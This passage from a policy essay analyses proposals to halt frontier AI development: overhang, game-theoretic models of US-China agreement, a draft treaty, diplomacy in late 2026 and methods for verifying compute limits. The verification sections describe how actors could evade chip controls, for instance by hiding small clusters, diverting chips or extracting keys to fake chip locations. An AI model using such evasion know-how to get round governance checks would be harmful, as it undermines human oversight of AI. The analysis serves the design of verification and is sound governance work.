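Stopping early can also be dangerous. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or even a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. One of the most common objections is that a pause creates an *overhang*, a buildup of unused potential for progress, such as chips or methods, that developers can use all at once when the pause ends.

Suppose, hypothetically, that companies double the computing power behind a frontier model every year, and that better methods double what each operation achieves. Each year's model then has four times the effective compute of the last, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times after three years. If governments halt frontier training for those three years, the size of the first model afterward depends on what kept improving in the meantime:

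| What improves during the halt | First model afterward, compared with the last one before |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The same effective compute |
| Chips only | 8 times as much |
| Chips and methods | 64 times as much |

If both chips and methods keep improving, the halt hardly delays the 64-fold model. It mainly removes the two smaller steps on the way, along with the chance to find problems while they are still manageable.

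A real halt would probably produce a smaller jump. Companies would have less reason to buy chips if they could not use them for training, although they would still need many to run existing models. Researchers would also find better methods more slowly without large training runs to test them on. When training restarted, governments could turn the jump back into three steps, for example by limiting each new model to four times the effective compute of the last and requiring a year between them.

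But officials would have to enforce those limits on companies that already had the chips. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, also expected countries outside the agreement to be catching up by then. According to Astral Codex Ten, she thought this would create pressure to lift the pause quickly, making a gradual restart difficult.

Overhang is therefore a strong objection to a short halt that covers only training and ends on a fixed date. It is a weaker objection to an agreement like Scher and colleagues' draft, which would also control chips and restrict research. But Bostrom warns of a more extreme failure, in which a very long halt might last only until people could run superintelligence on consumer hardware and nobody could govern it.

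### Work that moves elsewhere

A pause can also change who develops AI. Belrose predicted that the least safety-conscious researchers would join laboratories in countries that had not paused, and that many could do so remotely. Illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries could use computers abroad. A pause with an exemption for national security might move work into the military. Bostrom expects this to put more emphasis on destructive uses, reduce openness and perhaps make safety work less competent.

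The harm from a partial pause depends on how far behind the developers who continue are. A reckless laboratory with a hundredth of the computing power may be less dangerous, for a few years, than a careful one at the frontier. Countries that pause could also refuse to sell chips to those that do not. Manheim argued that most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims, and that international cooperation had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons.

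An agreement with no military exemption would address militarization, one of the worst possible outcomes of a pause, but generals would have to give up more. Bostrom thinks that an international ban on all new frontier systems might avoid militarization if governments could verify it effectively. A leading company can pause alone without a new regulator, and this drives less work into hiding, but the pause ends when a competitor catches up.

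### Lost credibility and political backlash

Bostrom's main worry about pausing too early is that people who live through a pointless pause may refuse another when they need it. He also warns that people who call for a pause could lose credibility if nobody listens and no catastrophe follows.

The 2023 letter gives some evidence on the second worry. Companies ignored it and no catastrophe followed, yet support for a halt grew. More than 134,000 people have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, over four times as many as signed the letter. Within the industry, Amodei and Pachocki now want to slow down. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki's hope that voluntary slowdowns will become common "until shared safety bars are established", which is close to what the letter asked for. AI's rapid progress probably explains more of this change than the letter does. Still, an ignored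 warning seems to do little lasting harm if later events make it look sensible. An actual pause could do much more harm if people lost their jobs and researchers learned nothing from it.

A pause might also start a political fight. Bostrom fears that AI companies would unite to play down the risks and push safety researchers aside, and that some campaigners would turn to violence. Belrose expected the question of when to lift a pause to become part of the culture war, "almost totally divorced from the actual state of safety research". But Bostrom acknowledges that even a failed campaign for a pause could bring more money for safety research, because funding it would be a more acceptable alternative.

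Holly Elmore, who led protests against AI in San Francisco, argued in the 2023 debate that campaigners should appeal directly to the public, because people in most Western countries disliked AI and wanted to stop it. Her strategy may work, but it could make a pause harder to end. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to last too long if it comes from a mass movement that stigmatizes superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

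### Safety research without new models

Belrose also thought a pause would hold back the safety research it was supposed to help, because researchers need advanced models to experiment on. She argued that earlier researchers, working mostly from theory, had produced ideas that still mislead the field, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an example. Another participant, Daniel Filan, replied that the book had described something like the direction alignment research later took. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a related objection, that researchers probably do their best safety work just before someone builds the AI they are worried about.

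A halt to new training would still let researchers study existing models. If Amodei is right, researchers could have learned little from the models available in 2023, so a pause then would have limited their work. A pause now would limit it less, because they have not yet fixed the faults in current models. They might also get some of the computing power that companies would otherwise use for training. Once they had learned what they could from current models, the pause would start to hold back their research.

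Belrose also warned that governments enforcing a pause might insist on approving safety projects one by one, because research that makes a model safer can also make it more capable. Tuberculosis researchers have already seen how a broad restriction can stop useful work.

### Building the ability to stop

Governments could prepare for a halt before deciding whether to have one. Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this "building the brakes". Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks safe development requires people to make progress on safety, judge how risky the next step is, and hold back when they need more time. Some opponents of restraint admit that humanity might survive only if it slows down, and he writes that their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in those cases.

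Carlsmith thinks that a large group of countries could restrain AI for at least a few years, but he doubts that they could do so for decades. They can find and control large data centers much more easily than they can stop people from inventing better methods. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued, a secret project with a fraction f of the leaders' compute could match a frozen frontier after

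8 × log₂(1/f) months

A project with a tenth of the compute would need about 27 months, and one with a hundredth would need about 53. The halving time is uncertain and could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, so the first project could take between 17 and 47 months. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a halt, although AI that does research could speed up progress again. He considers the first few years the most valuable for safety research anyway.

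Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make a similar proposal in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional arrangements needed to halt AI on demand. Governments would monitor advanced chips, agree on what a halt would forbid and decide how to respond to violations. MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of the plan argues that this work should begin before there is consensus on a halt because it could take years.

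A disaster that people recognized as a warning might later persuade governments to use the switch. MIRI adds that governments could also act without such a disaster, since a catastrophe might come with no warning. They would begin with a short pause to deal with the immediate danger, and use that time to set up a moratorium that could last for decades.

The off switch is a practical answer to Collingridge's dilemma. Governments that can still stop AI easily can wait for better evidence before deciding whether to do so. Skeptics can also support the switch more easily than a halt, since they can hope never to use it. But the switch depends on frontier AI needing large numbers of specialized chips from a few suppliers, so governments can't put off building it for very long.

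Barnett and Scher say that the ability to stop AI "should be uncontroversial", which seems too optimistic. Governments would have to track chips and claim the power to shut down private data centers before any emergency had persuaded the public that these measures were needed. The fact that nobody has used these powers yet will not reassure people who fear their abuse. Barnett and Scher also call their approach "not a complete strategy" and rate its risk of harmful political lock-in as medium. Governments would also need to agree on what should trigger a halt. Otherwise, they could spend the first weeks of an emergency arguing about whether it was serious enough.

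### Why restarting is harder than stopping

Developers can obey a halt by not training new models. Before they restart, someone has to judge that a particular new system is safe enough, which Carlsmith calls "green-lighting". Within one country, a company could send its evidence to a neutral regulator, as aircraft makers do. The regulator would keep the company's secrets from competitors and would not control the AI.

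Carlsmith doubts that this would work between rival states. If the United States wanted approval for a new model, international inspectors might have to study its most sensitive methods, and American officials would expect any Chinese inspector to pass them on. The leaked methods could help secret projects catch up, which would shorten the time the halt could last. The countries could share all their methods from the start, but the leader would give up its advantage. Neutral evaluators or AI tools might be able to check a model without revealing how it works, if both governments trusted them.

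Officials might also keep putting off the decision to end a pause. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but balks every time, and he sees this as one way a temporary halt could become permanent.

Carlsmith warns against requiring too much certainty before AI development resumes, because background risks such as engineered pandemics continue in the meantime. If ending a pause requires a formal proof of safety or near-universal agreement among scientists, the pause could continue long after it had started to do more harm than good. The "broad scientific consensus" in the Statement on Superintelligence could become such a standard, depending on who interprets it.

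He would prefer a series of decisions to one long pause. Developers would take each step only after meeting a safety standard, which regulators could adjust if unapproved projects were catching up. This amounts to managed continuation with an effective power to stop. It would avoid an all-or-nothing decision but bring back competitive pressure, because regulators would be most tempted to relax the standard just as a rival came close.

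How soon governments need rules for restarting AI development depends on how they plan to use a halt and how long they can sustain it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people are clever enough to solve alignment, so they would use the halt to make some people more intelligent first. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on changing human brains. He would rather have AI do much of the safety research, which could be faster but would require governments to let researchers run capable models during the halt. Governments that can sustain a halt for only three or four years need to negotiate the restart almost as soon as they stop, while those that could sustain one for decades could leave the rules for later.

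## Could rival states agree to halt?

A government may want a worldwide halt and still refuse to stop alone, because a rival could use the time to overtake it. Agreement therefore depends on what each state could gain by cheating and how much it trusts the others to comply. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how these two factors interact.

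### A game between two states

Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to halt frontier AI or race, without knowing what the other will do. For each outcome, the first number is how good it is for the United States, and the second is how good it is for China.

| | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

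If the other state halts with probability p, halting is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Halting is at least as good as racing when 3p ≥ p + 1, or when p is at least 50 percent.

Both states prefer a joint halt to any other outcome, but each will race if it seriously doubts that the other will halt. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only by working together but may each leave to chase a hare. The obstacle is mistrust, so talks and inspections can help just by making each side more confident that the other will keep to the halt.

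If the reward for racing alone rises from 2 to 4, racing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, which is always one point more than halting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both halted. Trust doesn't help, because even a state certain that its rival had halted would gain by racing.

Penalties can change this. If other countries detect a racing state with probability d and impose a penalty F, racing is worth 3p + 1 − dF, so halting is at least as good when dF ≥ 1. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the penalty must be at least 2. With a 10 percent chance, it must be at least 10, more than three times the value of the joint halt. This assumes that someone punishes a racing state even when both race. If only a state that has kept its promise to halt will punish the other, dF must be at least 1/p, so the less a state trusts its rival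 to halt, the larger the penalty must be.

### How beliefs about AI change the game

Leaders' beliefs about the danger determine which game they are in. Suppose winning the race safely is worth 4, a catastrophe is worth 0, and a state racing alone has a probability x of causing one. Racing alone is worth 4(1 − x). If the other payoffs stay the same, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is below 25 percent and a stag hunt when it is higher. The table assumes a 50 percent risk.

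Leaders who think that any superintelligence built soon would kill everyone face an easier choice. They see no benefit in racing, whether or not their rival races too, so they lose nothing by halting even if they distrust that rival.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act. It isn't enough in this game, because racing alone would still be worth 3.6. The result changes if leaders consider extinction much worse than losing to a rival. If they value extinction at −10 instead of 0, racing alone is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6, and a joint halt becomes the best outcome. Much of the disagreement about whether states could agree is about how leaders compare those two disasters.

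Each government also has to know what the other believes. A government that fears the technology will still race to develop it if it thinks its rival sees only the advantage of getting it first.

Other countries make the problem harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about anyone else, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. If ten countries could build superintelligence and each was independently 95 percent likely to comply, the chance that all ten complied would be 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has remained useful even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built nuclear weapons, but one country could make a halt on superintelligence fail completely if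 a single system is as dangerous as the halt's supporters fear.

### Why a race makes each side less careful

States that fail to agree still have to decide how carefully to proceed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled this choice for n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, using the winner's own s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

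A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, or ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

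s = μ/(en), and a risk of disaster of 1 − μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. The paper also gives formulas for teams that know their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. They produce these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of ability (μ) | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
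| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and so does a wider range of ability, because a team then gains less by cutting corners. More teams usually make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, teams' knowledge of their own and their rivals' abilities also adds to the danger, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

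Rivals can't verify a halt without learning about each other's progress. If the halt then collapsed, that knowledge might lead them to race more recklessly than if they had never negotiated. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, however, that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

The model assumes that there is one race with one winner, that every team feels the same enmity toward every other, and that everyone judges the danger correctly. Real governments may underestimate the danger and take more risks than the teams in the model. The teams also cannot choose to stop, so the model describes the danger of failing to agree but gives little evidence about how likely agreement is.

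### The case that racing is against a state's own interest

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that even a selfish state should not race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every area of thought. By their account, the case for racing rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it could dominate the world, a nation's security therefore depends on who gets it, and a rival is racing or probably will.

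They start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs in three steps. The last column, derived from their numbers, shows how likely the other state must be to hold back before holding back is the better choice.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never pays |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never pays |
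| Doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

The first revision includes dangers besides losing control of AI, and making AI do what its owners want would not remove them. A country that feared permanent defeat might attack before its rival finished. AI that could locate missile submarines might make a nuclear first strike look feasible.

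The second revision reflects doubts about the value of a narrow win. A state might need far more advanced AI than its rival to dominate it, and a rival close behind could steal the leading model or sabotage the data center running it. These doubts seem reasonable because the leading developers are only months ahead of their competitors, although AI that speeds up AI research could widen the gap.

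Most of the argument depends on the final revision. Before it, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The jump from 3 to 5 assumes that cooperation would work and bring large benefits, which people who favor racing deny. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs, not the exact numbers, so the 33 percent is only an illustration. Holding back is also a weaker demand than halting, since a state could hold back by developing AI slowly under strict safety rules.

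They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a state that races encourages its rival to do the same. In 2025 they thought no full race had begun, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries. Trump's talk of winning superintelligence has made that harder to believe.

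States could also deter each other. Under a proposal by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues, each power would threaten to sabotage any rival project aimed at superintelligence, with missile strikes as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time, but they worry that a government could start a war because it wrongly believed a rival had a secret data center. They have more confidence in agreements backed by inspections and sanctions, which would work like the penalty dF in the two-state game.

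### A treaty run by two rivals

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would be governed by an Executive Council, made up at first of only the two leading rivals, the United States and China. Acting only by consensus, the Council would set policy and appoint the head of a technical body to run the agreement from day to day. Either member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

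Other countries could join the treaty and might later win seats on the Council. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The coalition would deny outsiders AI chips and the machines that make them, and could add sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions" against a country trying to build superintelligence, including cyberattacks and military strikes on its hardware. The other members would agree not to treat a proportionate strike as an act of aggression.

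Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear inspection arrangement under which Taiwan accepts international inspectors without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The two vetoes make the treaty easier for Washington and Beijing to sign, because neither could be outvoted, but they also weaken it. A surprise inspection would need the Council's consensus, so either power could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would then have to rely on routine monitoring and its own spies to catch the other cheating. If either power found serious cheating, it could threaten only sanctions or an attack on a nuclear-armed state.

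Both powers would also have to agree to lift the halt. The treaty would have no end date, and the Council would hold a review conference every three years. Outside the treaty text, Scher and colleagues suggest possible exit conditions. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving alignment problems, and experts would have to agree that their methods worked. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to build the technology cautiously. Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. Even after all this, either government could keep the halt in place by refusing to amend the treaty, whereas keeping a moratorium in place at the whaling commission takes a quarter of the votes.

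A country could leave the treaty after giving 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it could still face protective actions afterward. These terms would make the halt more stable, since no member could use the treaty to prepare for a race and then leave with its chips, but they would also make governments much more reluctant to join.

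Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all of this at once. They describe one hypothetical path with six stages:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems each year and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
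4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Countries use the halt to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. They build it safely.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

By early December 2026, the United States and China had taken small steps that resemble the first two stages. Trump and Xi Jinping met three times that year. After their September summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both in nearly the same words, according to the two texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still used "AI".

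Neither the United States nor China had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments", according to Mills (2026) in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*.

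On November 19 the two leaders met again in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. They discussed superintelligence but did not go into what it meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. The day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

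At the United Nations on September 21, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On September 23 Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation and common standards for testing models. Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* but said they fell short of practical solutions. He wanted every country to license AI companies, halt recursive self-improvement and close its market to companies that failed basic safety requirements.

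None of these statements obliges any country to stop training a model. In the two-state game, an incident channel can make each side a little more confident about what the other is doing, but it doesn't reduce the reward for racing alone or penalize cheating.

### Why agreement looks unlikely

Both governments still treat AI as a contest. After the year's first summit, in May, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* concluded that strategic competition was unchanged and that further talks would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts. Heritage is a conservative American think tank, but little that happened later in the year contradicts that conclusion.

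Chinese observers have their own reasons for distrust. Before the September summit, state media and commentators said that Washington wanted to talk because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. They also expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI regardless, which they thought would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. The chip restrictions announced before the Shenzhen meeting would have confirmed that expectation. If a country believes its rival proposes a halt only when the rival is losing, it will see every proposal as a trick or a sign of weakness.

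A halt would also require both powers to give up more than most earlier arms agreements did. The American and Soviet governments kept their existing nuclear weapons when they limited testing, and states gave up germ weapons partly because they doubted the weapons were useful. Under a halt, the United States would give up its lead, and China its chance to catch up, in a technology that both expect to make them richer and stronger.

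### Why political will could change quickly

Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, argues that hostile states have agreed on difficult matters before. He cites the nuclear arms control of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98 percent of the world's nations have ratified. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, and less than five years later he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that abolished a class of nuclear missiles. The treaty was meant to last indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

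Hunt's better argument is that halting would serve the leading countries' own interests, because they are putting AI into their armed forces and would be among the first to suffer if they lost control of it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in. His position is like that of a player in a stag hunt, and it suggests that at least some of those racing would rather stop together.

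Some Chinese scholars are hopeful too. An analysis published by Fudan University (2026) after the May summit called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising".

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, but they believe it would if leaders understood the danger. That may not be enough, because an incident that shows how dangerous AI has become may also show how powerful it is, making a win look more valuable. In the two-state game, if a safe win is worth 4, a risk of 25 percent is enough to make a joint halt at least as good as racing alone. If the incident persuades leaders that a safe win is worth 8, the risk has to reach 62.5 percent. An accident in which a country lost control of its own AI would probably favor a halt, while a successful AI attack on an enemy could encourage racing.

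The best precedent for a quick change is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. By the following June they had agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals, and in August they signed the partial test ban. They moved that fast because their negotiators had been working on a ban since 1958. This is a good argument for drafting an AI treaty before anyone is ready to sign it. But even the missile crisis did not settle their dispute over checking for underground tests.

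## Could anyone check that AI development had stopped?

According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), by early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only in how many inspections each side would allow on its territory every year. The United States wanted seven, the Soviet Union offered three, and they never agreed on a number. An agreement to halt AI would depend even more on *verification*, the means by which parties check that the others are complying, because a forbidden training run produces no fallout or seismic waves to detect.

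The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines a halt mostly in quantities that inspectors can count. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to give approval after checking that the code used only methods on an approved list. The treaty would also require anyone with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to keep their chips at a declared and monitored site. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at standard precision. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists.

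To enforce these limits, inspectors would have to find existing chips, track new ones, tell permitted uses from forbidden training, and detect forbidden research.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Members would have 120 days to declare every cluster above the limit. Governments could compare the declarations with sales records, electricity use and satellite images, interview technicians, reward whistleblowers, and send inspectors to suspicious sites. All these methods exist today, but they work much better on large sites than on small ones.

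*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data center must be to escape outsiders' notice. The table combines its findings with Scher and colleagues' estimates of how quickly a cluster of each size could complete a banned training run.

| Size in H100s | Power use | Time to reach 10^24 operations | View from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 3 hours | Very hard to hide |
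| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 28 hours | Cooling equipment too large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 12 days | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 4 months | A 12-meter container |
| 16 | 0.016 megawatts | 2 years | Nothing unusual |

In one test, software that examined satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the world has between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centers of a megawatt or more, and the treaty would allow at most 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country.

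A government that deliberately hid a site could probably hide a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100 chips, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

Sales records narrow the search for chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, though it has matched only 15 percent to particular buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. An owner with about 100,000 of the untraced chips in one place could complete a banned training run in an afternoon.

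The task is this hard partly because the treaty's limit is so low. Aguirre has proposed banning only runs above 10^27 operations. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need more than three years for a run that size, which would give inspectors time to find it. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest runs had probably only just passed 10^26 by early 2026. A limit of 10^27, though easier to check, would therefore have let developers go on building bigger models.

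### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to control because few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Under the treaty, inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory through testing and assembly to a declared site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

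Koopmanschap and Barten consider this system sturdier than the search for hidden chips, because nobody could now build a secret factory for frontier chips. If it worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden clusters only once, when the treaty began, because any chips they missed would age and their owners could not replace them. China's growing chip industry makes the system harder to run, since foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

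Inspectors would also have to make very few mistakes, because the industry produces so many chips. Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A thief who diverted one in a thousand of that quarter's chips could complete a banned training run in about six days.

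Inspectors can count chips in person, a method that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes as established but invasive. A second method, which the same paper classes as novel but not invasive, measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometers from the server. However, each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

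### Telling permitted use from forbidden training

Most data centers would stay open under the treaty to run existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a finished model (*inference*) from training a new one on the same chips.

The most practical approach may be to slow the connections between chips. Chips training a model together have to exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. Each group could then serve users, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology. The approach would stop working if someone found a good way to train models over slow connections, which is one reason the treaty would restrict research on such methods.

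Companies could also log every job their chips perform, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check that the results matched. The inspectors would need a data center that both governments trusted with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A secure processor attached to each chip could keep a more reliable record. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of this processor in less than two years.

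The technical tools were still not ready in December 2026, according to the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026). David, who says he is not an expert, concludes that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The treaty provides for this by requiring owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Inspectors can easily confirm that a data center is off, but the public would lose services that the treaty is supposed to preserve, and the halt might lose public support as a result.

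Other researchers would start with more modest measures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much compute they use for research, safety work and customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) argues that basic logs would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. That may be accurate enough for a limit on the pace of development, but it would not be for the treaty. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, 6 percent is 60,000 H100s, enough to complete a banned run in less than five hours.

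Inspectors may now need to watch inference as well. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that running existing models would bring superintelligence much closer. METR's finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research makes that assumption doubtful. If a finished model can invent better training methods, inspectors need to know what people are asking it to do. Companies already scan conversations with software for requests about biological weapons and could scan for AI research too, but proving to a foreign government that they had scanned everything would be much harder.

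### How long the limits would last

Even perfect control of chips would buy only a limited time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Researchers call this *algorithmic progress*, although much of it comes from better training data. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. After t years, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take

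10^24 / 3^t

This reaches 10^22 when t = ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. From then on, anyone could train such a model without telling the inspectors.

The 16-chip allowance would become a problem sooner. Suppose the chips run at standard precision and achieve 40 percent of their top speed, which is realistic for training. In a year they could do

16 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 operations

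In a year, 16 chips could do a fifth of the banned amount of computation, or 20 times the level at which a training run needs approval. Nobody monitors these chips, so the approval rule would depend on their owners' honesty. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after about a year and a half, a year's work on the 16 chips would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 operations to train now. Scher and colleagues assume the chips use a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic at 50 percent of top speed, which would shorten the year and a half to about eight months.

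The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023. It is close to the eight-month halving time that Carlsmith cites. Their estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 2 to 22 months for the halving time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two other estimates of three- to fourfold a year.

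Several newer estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with a range of 2- to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found rates of 16- to 60-fold a year for models released from 2023 to 2025, and forecast about 20-fold over the following year. The table shows how long the treaty's limits would last at different rates. The last column is for a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today, close to the largest training runs of early 2026.

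| Yearly fall in compute needed | A 10^24 model drops below 10^22 | 16 chips could match a 10^24 model in a year's work | 16 chips could match a 10^26 model in a year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end for Epoch AI and MIRI) | 6.6 years | 2.3 years | 9 years |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 4.2 years | 1.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 2 years | 8 months | 2.7 years |
| 20-fold (MIRI) | 1.5 years | 6 months | 2.1 years |
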